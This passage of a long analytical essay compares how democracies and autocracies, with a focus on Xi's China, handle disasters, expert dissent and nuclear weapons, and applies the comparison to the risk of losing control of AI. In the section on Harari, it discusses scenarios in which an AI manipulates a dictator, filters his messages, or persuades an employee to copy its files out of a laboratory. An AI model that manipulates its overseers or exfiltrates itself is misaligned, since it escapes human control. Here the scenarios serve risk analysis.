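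Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark*, published by the World Peace Foundation, compares famines with a score for freedom of expression. Most famines, and especially the largest, happened where people had little freedom to speak. Among the countries that earlier researchers had studied as exceptions, those with freer speech had famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people, apart from southern Sudan's in 1988. According to Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025), the foundation's historical dataset leaves out famines below that size. A famine that a government stops early may therefore go uncounted, so such a list can't separate how often famines begin from how well governments respond.

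In the exceptions among democracies, the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967 and north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, the victims had little influence over the national government. An elected government might likewise be slow to act if its country's AI systems mainly harmed foreigners. Voters would have a much stronger reason to demand action if loss of control threatened everyone. But they can't punish a government for a danger they haven't noticed, and a failure inside an AI laboratory is harder to see than hunger.

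### Earthquakes and other natural disasters

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared yearly disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. False reporting can't easily explain the result for democracies, because autocracies that hid deaths would have looked safer than they were.

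Later research has found similar results. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) reviews earlier studies and finds that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability, while corruption increases it. It also finds that countries with a larger public sector are better at preventing harm from extreme events. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) lists higher income, lower inequality, less corruption and more democracy as features that earlier researchers had linked to fewer deaths. These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from democracy.

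Research on earthquakes is more relevant to China because it separates different kinds of autocracy. Governments can prevent many earthquake deaths by enforcing building codes, but many don't. In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) found more deaths in corrupt countries and in autocracies whose ruling parties were weak as institutions. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 1960 to 2005, they also found more deaths in young democracies than in old ones.

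By this measure, China should do better than the average autocracy, since the Communist Party has a large organisation that reaches into every province. A strong party gives officials a reason to care about results that appear only years later, such as the lives a building code saves in the next earthquake. This advantage would shrink if one leader came to dominate the party. Keefer and colleagues measured how well governments enforce building rules, so their results can't show whether Xi's third term has reduced the advantage in AI policy.

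### COVID-19 and the missing deaths

Early in the pandemic, autocracies seemed to be doing better than democracies, judging by official death counts. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) describes what some researchers call the "efficient autocracy" view, that these governments could act more drastically because they had less regard for individual rights. Other researchers suspected that autocracies were hiding deaths, or had an advantage unrelated to their politics, such as younger populations.

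Reported COVID deaths can be checked against excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. If a country normally has 10,000 deaths in a month but has 13,000 during an outbreak, its excess mortality is 3,000. If its government reports only 500 COVID deaths, 2,500 deaths are unexplained. Some of those people may have missed cancer treatment or died of COVID without being tested, so the gap doesn't prove that the government lied. But to hide the gap, a government would also have to falsify or withhold its total death count.

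Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared official COVID deaths with excess deaths in 93 countries from March 2020 to December 2021. They adjusted for reported infections, age, vaccination, income, strictness of restrictions and government effectiveness. They estimated that the most democratic countries had about four more official COVID deaths a month per 100,000 people than the most autocratic ones, but about nine fewer excess deaths. The gap between excess and official deaths was therefore 12.7 per 100,000 a month larger in the most autocratic countries. In a country of 50 million people, that would be 6,350 more unexplained deaths every month.

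The evidence for under-reporting is much stronger than the evidence that autocracies lost more people. The result on excess deaths was only marginally significant, and it lost significance when Neumayer and Plümper added 65 countries whose total deaths the World Health Organization had estimated with a model. That model uses official COVID deaths as an input, so a government that hid deaths would also have lowered its estimated excess mortality. Turkey, for example, stopped publishing its total deaths. Better data might therefore strengthen the result, but the available figures are not enough to know.

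Because the model adjusts for reported infections, it also leaves out most of the benefit of preventing them, which is how China kept deaths low. Autocracies that hid deaths probably hid infections too. If so, the model would treat an autocracy that had many infections as comparable to a democracy that had few, making the autocracy's treatment of patients look worse than it was.

The data also end a year before China suddenly dropped its restrictions in December 2022, so they exclude most of its pandemic deaths. Outside estimates of deaths over the following two months run to more than a million.

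*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit from democracy in 80 countries in 2020. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, compared with an average of 923. But the sample included only ten authoritarian and 11 partly authoritarian states, so the study mostly compared strong democracies with weaker ones. The link was also much stronger for political culture, which includes public support for democratic institutions, than for elections. People who trust their government may follow its health advice more readily, and some autocracies might also have that trust.

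These studies and the research on famine and earthquakes broadly agree, but they are less independent than they seem. Plümper and Neumayer worked on three of them, and most researchers use the same few indices of democracy.

### Accidents with machines

Industrial accidents are a closer parallel to AI than natural disasters such as earthquakes, because companies and governments build dangerous machines on purpose and gain from running them. However, no study appears to compare regimes well on industrial, nuclear or dam accidents.

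Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for a reliable statistical comparison of regime types. Of the three best-known reactor accidents, two happened in democracies (Three Mile Island and Fukushima) and one in the Soviet Union (Chernobyl), but democracies have run most of the world's reactors. The Soviet Union also kept quiet about other nuclear accidents, including a 1957 explosion of radioactive waste in the Urals that it did not admit for three decades.

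A single dam failure can decide a comparison between regime types. When the Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975, about 26,000 people drowned, according to the official count. Estimates that include deaths from the disease and hunger that followed exceed 100,000. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which collects data on severe energy accidents, has published death rates for hydropower with and without Banqiao because that one disaster changes them so much. It also groups countries by whether they belong to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, so its figures can't separate the effect of regime type from that of wealth.

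The deadliest chemical accident, which killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, is a counterexample, because India was a democracy with a free press. A fair comparison between countries would need to account for the number and age of their plants and the safety equipment the owners could afford. It would also need accident records that don't depend on newspapers, because an explosion that journalists can't report may never enter an international database.

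### The best and worst records

The deadliest famines of the twentieth century point to a difference at the extremes. Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and North Korea all had famines that killed hundreds of thousands or millions of people. No independent democracy has had one close to the largest of these. (The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about three million people, but Britain ruled India then and Bengalis had no vote in British elections.)

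In Plümper and Neumayer's data, famine deaths vary more in autocracies than in democracies, but almost all of the difference comes from Bangladesh. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results are spread, is 297,000 deaths for famines in autocracies and 83,000 in democracies. Without Bangladesh, the figure for autocracies falls to about 70,000, slightly below that for democracies. The case for greater variation therefore depends on a few extreme famines, though these are also the ones that matter most.

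Greater variation could raise the risk of losing control of AI if ordinary care is enough to align it, but lower the risk if alignment takes extraordinary care. Suppose governments' caution follows a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 60 for both kinds of state but a standard deviation of 10 for democracies and 20 for autocracies. If any score above 30 is enough to keep control, about one democracy in 700 and one autocracy in 15 would lose it. If only a score above 80 is enough, about 2% of democracies and 16% of autocracies would keep control.

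A leading China would not be a typical autocracy. It is much richer than most countries that have had famines, and its government can reach nearly every town. But its results have varied widely under the same party, which presided over the deadliest famine in history and, until late 2022, one of the lowest COVID death rates in the world. Regime type did not change between the two, and most of the difference comes from which policy the leadership chose and how long it persisted.

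### A risk that has never occurred

There are no rates of AI loss of control to compare between regimes, because nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in a way that people couldn't reverse. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If the yearly risk were 26%, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, so ten years without one would barely rule out a risk that high. No autocracy has led in AI, so we don't have even this weak evidence about one.

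Research on earthquakes suggests that this lack of experience is itself dangerous. Keefer and colleagues found that earthquakes of the same strength kill fewer people where earthquakes are common, because governments there have more reason to prepare. A country that has never had a serious earthquake tends to have weak buildings. Every country similarly lacks experience with an irreversible loss of control over AI.

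Safety measures that have always worked can increase the damage when they fail. *Political economy of natural disaster damage* (2014) gives the example of a dam, which encourages people to put more wealth in the area below it. An AI developer that trusts its test environment might likewise run more agents inside it and give them access to more tools. Democracies face this risk as much as autocracies do, and rich countries may face more of it because they can afford more safeguards to rely on.

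We can learn little about AI from the death rates, since they depend heavily on hospitals, building codes and food supplies. The gap between official and excess COVID deaths is more relevant because it reflects what governments do with information that embarrasses them, and there is no obvious reason why they would be more honest about an escaped AI agent than about COVID deaths. But, like inflated growth figures, the gap can't show whether the rulers themselves were deceived.

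## Personalist rule and errors made at the top

Many political scientists explain why one party can govern so differently at different times by looking at how much one person can decide alone. Senior colleagues who can remove a leader can also tell him he is wrong. In a personalist regime, colleagues owe the leader their jobs and sometimes their lives, so few will risk contradicting him.

For AI, personalist rule mostly affects the leader's judgement. A warning about an escaped system could reach him within hours, and he could still dismiss it.

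### What changes when a leader dies

It is hard to measure how much leaders matter, because bad economic times often cause them to lose power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, since such deaths rarely depend on the state of the economy. It compares each country's growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after.

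Growth changed more around these deaths than it usually did in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six) adds 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 23% richer after ten years. They detected no effect in democracies. The deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, so the finding is that autocracies gain more from good leaders and lose more from bad ones.

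Autocracies with political parties also showed no detectable effect, while those without parties showed a strong one, which suggests that a party can restrain its leader. But a party evidently can't restrain a leader who is able to purge it. Mao, one of the most dramatic cases in the data, led a party with millions of members, and China grew by 1.7% a year under him and 5.9% a year afterwards.

These subgroups are small, and autocracies' growth figures are unreliable. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) also found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. Researchers can therefore say that leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies, but they usually can't say which leaders were good, even afterwards.

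### Wars and bombs

The political scientist Jessica Weeks found a similar split in decisions about war. According to UW–Madison's *Jessica Weeks*, she calls regimes with influential party elites "machines" and those with unchecked leaders, such as Saddam Hussein, "bosses" or "strongmen". *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) compared how often different regimes started military disputes. Personalist regimes were more belligerent overall than democracies, but machines were not. Weeks argues that this is because nobody in a personalist regime can reliably punish the leader for a reckless war, and because the people who win that kind of power tend to be comfortable with violence. Some of the difference could also come from the regions these regimes are in.

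Earlier studies of nuclear weapons had found that regime type hardly mattered, but most had compared democracies with all autocracies together. In *Making it Personal* (2012), Christopher Way and Weeks separated out the personalist regimes and found that they were pursuing a bomb in 5.4% to 7% of their years, depending on which list of weapons programmes is used, compared with 2.1% to 2.7% for all other regimes.

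Slow programmes could inflate that difference, because a regime that tries and fails for 30 years adds 30 years to the count. Way and Weeks also estimated the chance of starting a programme, and in one version personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. This estimate is less certain because there were only 15 to 17 starts.

Their explanation of why dictators seek nuclear weapons may apply to AI too. A dictator who fears a coup doesn't want a strong army. Saddam, for example, restricted communication even among his senior officers, so they could barely plan or train together. A nuclear weapon gives such a dictator military power controlled by scientists, who can't overthrow him by force as an army could. AI-driven weapons and surveillance would offer much the same advantage.

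Personalist regimes are worse at building nuclear weapons, however. Seven countries started dedicated programmes to build them before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, blames the decline on rulers who bully their scientists. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

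Hymans thinks China got its bomb because the Party kept Mao away from the project long enough. Stalin also left his nuclear physicists a good deal of professional freedom, so even a highly personalist dictatorship can protect a project that the ruler badly wants.

Other scholars doubt that management explains so much. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, one reviewer wanted Hymans to pay more attention to rival explanations, and another was not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures. North Korea is a difficult case for his argument. Hymans (2008), in *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions*, suggested that the regime might not be able to build a bomb, but in 2017 it tested a device several times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

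If Hymans is broadly right, a thoroughly personalist state would struggle to take the lead in AI. If China overtook the United States, it would presumably have left its engineers enough freedom to do good work. But power could become more personal after that, and badly run AI projects can fail in a worse way than badly run bomb projects, which usually produce no bomb. An AI laboratory with a 45-day deadline might still produce a very capable model without running the tests that would have revealed its faults.

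### Lysenko and the geneticists

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that farmers could change a crop's heredity by changing its surroundings, for example by chilling its seeds. In the 1930s the government wanted better crops quickly. Lysenko promised a new variety of wheat in under three years, while plant breeders said they normally needed about ten.

Almost every trained geneticist knew that Trofim Lysenko was wrong. The most famous of them, Nikolai Vavilov, opposed him openly. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

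The objections also reached the top of the Party. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Party's science department and whose father was one of Stalin's closest colleagues, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Stalin was furious, and he edited the report that Lysenko gave at a conference that August. Lysenko announced there that the Central Committee had approved it. *Pravda* printed Zhdanov's apology as the conference ended. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, and perhaps 3,000 biologists lost their jobs.

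Stalin treated physics differently from agriculture. In 1949 the authorities called off a planned conference that was meant to condemn ideas in modern physics as bourgeois. According to a well-known but uncertain story, the scientists building the bomb warned that it depended on those ideas, and Stalin said he could always shoot them later. If the physicists were wrong, a bomb test would soon have shown it. Poor harvests had many possible causes, so Lysenko could blame the weather or saboteurs. Alignment is closer to agriculture in this respect, because a model that behaves well in tests may still have the wrong goals.

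Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin died in 1953. About 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, but Khrushchev liked and protected him. Lysenko lost his institute only in 1965, a few months after Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev from power. This fits the theory that leaders who can be removed are easier to correct, but Khrushchev's colleagues had many other complaints about him, and the correction came more than 20 years after Vavilov's death.

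### Zero-COVID and its end

China's zero-COVID policy used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stop every outbreak, and in 2020 and 2021 it probably saved a very large number of lives. The Omicron variant spread much faster and made the policy far more expensive. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months.

Experts in China could see that the policy would have to end and that the country wasn't ready. In April Zhong Nanshan, the country's best-known respiratory doctor, co-wrote a journal article arguing that China couldn't pursue the policy for ever. Censors soon removed discussion of it from Chinese social media. In May researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere estimated that an unprepared reopening could kill about 1.55 million people, and that vaccinating more older people and supplying antiviral drugs would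 prevent most of those deaths. The leadership had also seen Omicron kill thousands of people in Hong Kong earlier that year, most of them old and not fully vaccinated. At that time, only about half of people over 80 in mainland China had received two doses.

Xi had tied himself personally to the zero-COVID policy. On 5 May 2022 he chaired a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, which promised to fight anyone who distorted, doubted or denied it. After that, an official who proposed a timetable for reopening could look disloyal. Local governments kept spending heavily on testing, and by late November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster.

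On 24 November a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city that had been under restrictions for months. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Protests spread to several large cities, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most restrictions. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine at the start of a winter wave of infections that caused most of China's pandemic deaths.

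The protests were only part of the reason for the change. Infections had already reached record levels and officials had begun to relax the rules in November, so the policy may have been failing anyway. Many ordinary people also supported it because they feared the virus. Still, the government had warnings and several months to act on them, and officials had a strong reason not to prepare for a change that Xi had ruled out. AI researchers could be in the same position if a leader had publicly promised that the country would not slow down.

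### A phone standard that nobody wanted

Collective leadership also makes mistakes. Around 2000 the Chinese government backed a domestic standard for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned company Datang had developed with Siemens. The government wanted to pay less to foreign patent holders and to build up Chinese equipment makers. The technology was late, so officials held back 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service.

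They then assigned the standard to China Mobile, the largest phone company in the world. Its managers would have preferred the European standard, which suited their existing network and already had plenty of handsets. But the state owned the company and the Party appointed its top executives. China Mobile couldn't sell the iPhone until 2014, and its customers were slow to switch to 3G. At the end of 2012 it had almost two-thirds of China's mobile subscribers but under two-fifths of those on 3G.

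Hu Jintao led China for most of this period and had to share power with eight other members of the Standing Committee, so personal rule does not explain the 3G decision. The government gave China Mobile's two competitors licences for foreign standards, which limited the damage and let everyone compare the results. Shanghai's residents had no such comparison in 2022, because every city had to follow the same COVID policy. Supporters of the 3G decision say it gave Chinese engineers experience that helped them with 4G and 5G.

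### Elected leaders who overrule experts

Thabo Mbeki, who became South Africa's president in 1999, publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. His government held back antiretroviral drugs, which were already saving lives elsewhere. In 2000 more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that the evidence that HIV causes AIDS was clear, but Mbeki didn't change his mind. His party held about two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and few of its members opposed him openly.

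Campaigners sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide a drug that helps stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. The next year the cabinet approved a national treatment programme. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that the government's delays had led to more than 330,000 deaths by 2005.

Mbeki's critics stayed out of prison, and South Africa changed course within about four years, whereas Lysenko's influence lasted three decades. But an enormous number of people died because of those four years. An American president who ignored AI researchers could do similar harm before a court or an election stopped him.

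### How personal Xi's rule is

Scholars agree that Xi is more powerful than his two predecessors, but disagree about how much has changed. Susan Shirk, a political scientist who worked on China policy in the Clinton administration, wrote in 2018 that China had returned to personalistic rule. In *Overreach* (2022) she argues that officials compete to show loyalty by going further than Xi asks, and that he hears little criticism. But she also traces some of China's mistakes to the collective leadership under Hu, when each powerful group got its own way.

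Joseph Fewsmith, in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), doubts that China had much institutional rule to lose. He argues that Jiang Zemin and Hu also depended on personal networks, and that the Party's rules on succession were weaker than they looked. Joseph Torigian similarly argues that prestige, damaging information about rivals, and control of the army and police decided the struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao more than votes or rules did. On this view, colleagues' power to remove a leader was always uncertain.

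Kerry Brown, a former British diplomat in Beijing, disagrees with Shirk for another reason. In *Xi* (2022) he argues that Xi's power comes from the Party and that he uses it to strengthen the Party, unlike Mao, who was willing to tear it apart. But a strong party that always carries out the leader's wishes would not correct him any better than a weak one.

Way and Weeks' method offers a more concrete test. They score each ruler on eight questions and count Mao and Stalin as personalist but not Jiang or Khrushchev. Applied to Xi, the questions give mixed answers:

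- Does the leader choose most of the top party body? Probably yes. In 2022 several of Xi's former subordinates joined the Standing Committee, while Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left at 67, although custom would have let them stay.
- Does he control the security forces personally? Largely yes. He chairs the commission that commands the army, and in October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the commission's vice-chairmen.
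- Has he imprisoned dissenting officers? This is unclear. The official charge in most cases was corruption.
- Is his heir a relative or a member of his clan? No, and he has named no heir at all.
- Do specialists regard the Politburo as a rubber stamp? They disagree.

This puts Xi closer to personal rule than Jiang or Hu but well short of Mao. The most important question for AI is whether colleagues could make Xi drop a policy. That is harder to answer, because outsiders know of no confirmed case and would probably not hear about one.

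Xi is 73, so he might not be in charge if China took the lead in the 2030s. The Party congress due in 2027 may reveal whether he plans to hand over power. If he leaves without a clear successor, his rivals may compete for control of the strongest AI systems while nobody has the authority to shut them down.

### One ruler to persuade

Harari thinks an AI could take over an autocracy more easily than a democracy, mainly because it would need to influence only one person. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies.

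In *Nexus*, Harari uses the Roman emperor Tiberius as an example. After Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled which messages reached him and used this position to destroy rivals in the emperor's name. Harari imagines an AI in the same role. It wakes a dictator at night to say that his defence minister is planning a coup and asks for permission to strike first. If the dictator believes the AI, it can use him to remove anyone it chooses. If he ignores a true warning, he may be killed before morning.

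A suspicious ruler might refuse to give an AI that much power. Saddam, who wouldn't let his officers work together, might have been just as reluctant to connect them all to one AI system. But rulers like him still have to rely on somebody, and they tend to put great trust in very few people. Saddam put Hussein Kamel in charge of Iraq's nuclear weapons program, and in 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan and talked to UN weapons inspectors. Suspicion also makes a ruler doubt true warnings. In 1941 Stalin rejected repeated reports that Germany was about to invade, partly because he thought Britain wanted to trick him into a war.

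Having more decision-makers makes an AI less likely to get what it needs if all of them must agree, but more likely if any one of them can provide it. As an invented example, suppose the AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one person. If it needs permission from a single ruler, it succeeds 20% of the time. If it needs five independent officials to agree, it succeeds about 0.03% of the time. But if it only needs one of five employees to copy its files to an outside server, it succeeds 67% of the time. The chance of persuading all five officials would probably be higher in practice, because an argument that worked on one would be more likely to work on the next.

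Harari's argument is therefore strongest once governments rely on AI for policing, military command or advice to the leader, areas where a democracy usually needs several people's consent. It is much weaker for an AI escaping from a laboratory, which no president or general secretary has to approve. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius eventually learned what Sejanus was doing from a letter that his sister-in-law Antonia sent by a trusted slave, and he had Sejanus executed. If an AI handled all of a ruler's messages, such a letter might never reach him.

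## China's nuclear restraint as a guide to its handling of AI

A leader whom nobody dares to contradict can also hold a country to a cautious policy for decades. Mao thought that a few nuclear weapons were enough, and until recently China kept one of the smallest arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers. Anyone who expects Beijing to be careful with AI can point to this record, because the Party chose restraint with a technology that it fully controlled and that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

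### A small force for striking back

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This pledge is still official policy and applies "at any time and under any circumstances".

In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), the political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros describe the strategy behind the pledge. China wanted enough weapons for some to survive a surprise attack and inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker, and it saw little use for more. Soviet planners, by contrast, had come to believe by the 1980s that a country could win a nuclear war and that striking first gave an advantage.

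For decades China barely met its own standard. Ten years after its first nuclear test, it probably had about 75 warheads, plus tens of bombs for aircraft. In the mid-1980s the American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times the size of China's. Most Chinese missiles sat in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and fuel them before launch. China had no system to warn of incoming missiles. In the early 1990s it reportedly had only four missiles that could reach Washington.

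China also keeps its warheads apart from its missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly all of them are still in storage, some in a central depot in the Qinling mountains. Only the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, can order a launch. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites an estimate that China has about 34 warheads on missiles or otherwise ready for use, compared with roughly 1,800 each for the United States and Russia.

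Storing warheads apart from missiles protects against mistakes without relying on anyone's good judgement. If a radar operator misreads a signal or an officer has a mental breakdown, a missile without a warhead can't start a nuclear war.

### Beliefs, Party control and poverty

Fravel and Medeiros think a lack of money explains at most part of why China's arsenal was small. Defence took between 14% and 26% of government spending from 1967 to 1982, and China had finished developing two types of missile that it could have produced in large numbers. By the mid-1980s it had also developed a neutron bomb, a weapon suited to stopping columns of Soviet tanks, but never deployed it. When the economy boomed in the late 1990s, the arsenal still grew slowly.

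Fravel and Medeiros put more weight on what China's leaders believed. Mao and Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful for deterring nuclear attack and resisting blackmail, but not for winning battles. Mao reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop building nuclear weapons when it could counterattack.

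Party control kept those beliefs in place. The army answers to the Party, so officers did not question Mao's or Deng's ideas about strategy. Secrecy was so strict that many officers in the missile force couldn't tell their families what they worked on. The military also had few people who could have developed a rival theory. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966 to 1976, the authorised staff of the military's main research academy fell from 1,000 to 300. Some Chinese strategists later argued for a doctrine of limited nuclear war-fighting, but the leadership kept the old one.

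Much of this evidence comes from speeches that the Party chose to publish, and Mao had an obvious reason to tell visitors that six bombs were enough when he had few. The undeployed neutron bomb is better evidence, because the leaders gave up something they already had.

If Fravel and Medeiros are right, China's nuclear restraint lasted because its top leaders held a cautious view that nobody could challenge, not because of open debate or because officials talked a leader out of a larger arsenal. The same political system carried out the Great Leap Forward. The implications of the nuclear record for AI therefore depend heavily on what China's leader believes AI is for.

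### Risks in the weapons programme

China was less careful in developing nuclear weapons than in limiting how many it built. On 27 October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. The missile flew about 900 kilometres to the Lop Nor test site, where the warhead exploded with the force of about 12,000 tonnes of TNT, slightly less than the Hiroshima bomb. Engineers had practised with dummy warheads, but an earlier version of the missile had crashed on its first flight in 1962. A failure in 1966 could have dropped a nuclear weapon near inhabited places.

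The Soviet Union had carried out a similar test over its own land in 1956. The United States launched its nearest equivalent from a submarine over the Pacific in 1962. This was safer for Americans, but US bomb tests in the 1950s had already exposed people in the Marshall Islands to dangerous fallout.

The Cultural Revolution reached the weapons programme too. Rival factions fought inside the ministry that built the missiles, and in 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of its leading materials scientists. Zhou Enlai, the premier, had the army protect other scientists named on a list. According to later Chinese accounts, military investigators at the nuclear weapons plant in Qinghai treated accidents as sabotage and persecuted many of the staff. Staff who noticed a fault therefore had good reason not to report it.

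None of this stopped the programme from meeting its goals. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb and faster than any other country had managed. A government that judged the programme only by its results would have seen little wrong with it.

Fear of a stronger enemy also led China to skip checks. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that after Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969, China rushed the warhead for one missile into production before its proof test. An AI developer faces the same temptation when it hears that a rival is about to release a much better model.

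China was also careless about the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. American officials concluded that it gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. Libya bought documents with Chinese text from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and handed them over in 2004. China could not recall the design once it had left the country, just as a developer cannot recall a model's published weights.

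### The build-up since 2019

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. The American defence department put the number in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030 (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

The independent and official estimates agree partly because both assume that China has made warheads for missiles it is still deploying. Kristensen and colleagues get above 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to new silos, the underground shafts from which missiles are launched.

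Forecasts are even less reliable. China added only about 20 warheads in 2025 by one estimate, and it would need to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. American intelligence predicted in 1984 that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which was far too high. More recent errors have been underestimates. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the then commander of American nuclear forces as saying that China had outpaced every estimate they had made. Even 1,500 warheads, the Pentagon's earlier projection for 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile.

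Since 2020 China has also been building about 350 missile silos, 320 of them in three desert fields. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 now hold missiles, though Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the Pentagon as saying these missiles are "very likely intended to support" an early-warning counterstrike, in which China would launch after a warning of attack but before the enemy's warheads land.

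An early-warning counterstrike would give China's leaders much less time to notice a mistake. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, so the leaders would have some twenty minutes to decide whether the alert was real. Under the old approach, they could wait until they knew that a nuclear weapon had exploded before preparing their reply.

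False alerts do happen. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

China may not have fully adopted this posture. In a 2021 exercise, a commander who learned that an enemy missile would hit his unit in five minutes ordered his troops to launch immediately, but it is unclear from the report whether his missiles were nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues think that the silos and satellites could also serve the old strategy by helping the force survive. The United States and Russia have had similar systems for decades.

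In July 2023 Xi removed the commander and political commissar of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, and replaced them with officers from the navy and air force. American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly. If so, officials and suppliers passed off faulty equipment in the programme that China's leaders had most reason to check.

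Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make Xi less likely to hand warheads to the military in peacetime. A ruler who distrusts his officers has reason to keep the weapons from them, whatever he thinks about nuclear safety.

### Conviction or a stage

Hui Zhang argues that China has kept the same nuclear strategy but now applies it to a different adversary. China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union, and once it could hit Soviet cities, it stopped producing material for bombs. It had almost no ability to strike the United States, then almost an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. American weapons could find and destroy missiles more accurately, and American defences might intercept the few that survived. Xi's government set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

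A country can build up its arsenal suddenly while its aim stays the same. As an invented example, suppose China has 20 missiles and each has a 10% chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance that at least one survives is 88%. If better American sensors cut each missile's chance to 2%, the chance that any survives falls to 33%, and China would need about 104 missiles to get back to 88%. A planner who believed something like these numbers would not feel he was abandoning restraint by building more.

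Others think China's attitude has changed. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks Beijing's approach was never as philosophically distinctive as people believed. He attributes the build-up largely to a belief that Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. On this view, China wants its arsenal to provide political weight as well as a secure ability to retaliate, and it is not obvious how many warheads would provide enough political weight.

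China's belief about what nuclear weapons are for seems to have been a conviction, while the small size of its arsenal seems to have depended on who the enemy was. The Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* summarises a 2015 prediction by Fiona Cunningham and Fravel that China would expand its arsenal modestly and keep its strategy. They knew the doctrine as well as any outsider, but they were wrong about the size of the force. So far they have been right that China would keep its no-first-use pledge and its focus on retaliation. Deng had hinted in 1981 that the size of the arsenal could change, when he told others that China would have more weapons if its rivals had more.

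China has never had to keep its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first in a war it was losing. Chinese officials have said privately that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hits their nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the regime.

### The Soviet retaliation system

The Soviet Union, also a single-party state for most of its history, took a very different approach to surviving a surprise attack. In the mid-1980s it brought into service a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The journalist David Hoffman described it in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with people who had worked on it:

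- In a crisis the leadership could switch the system on.
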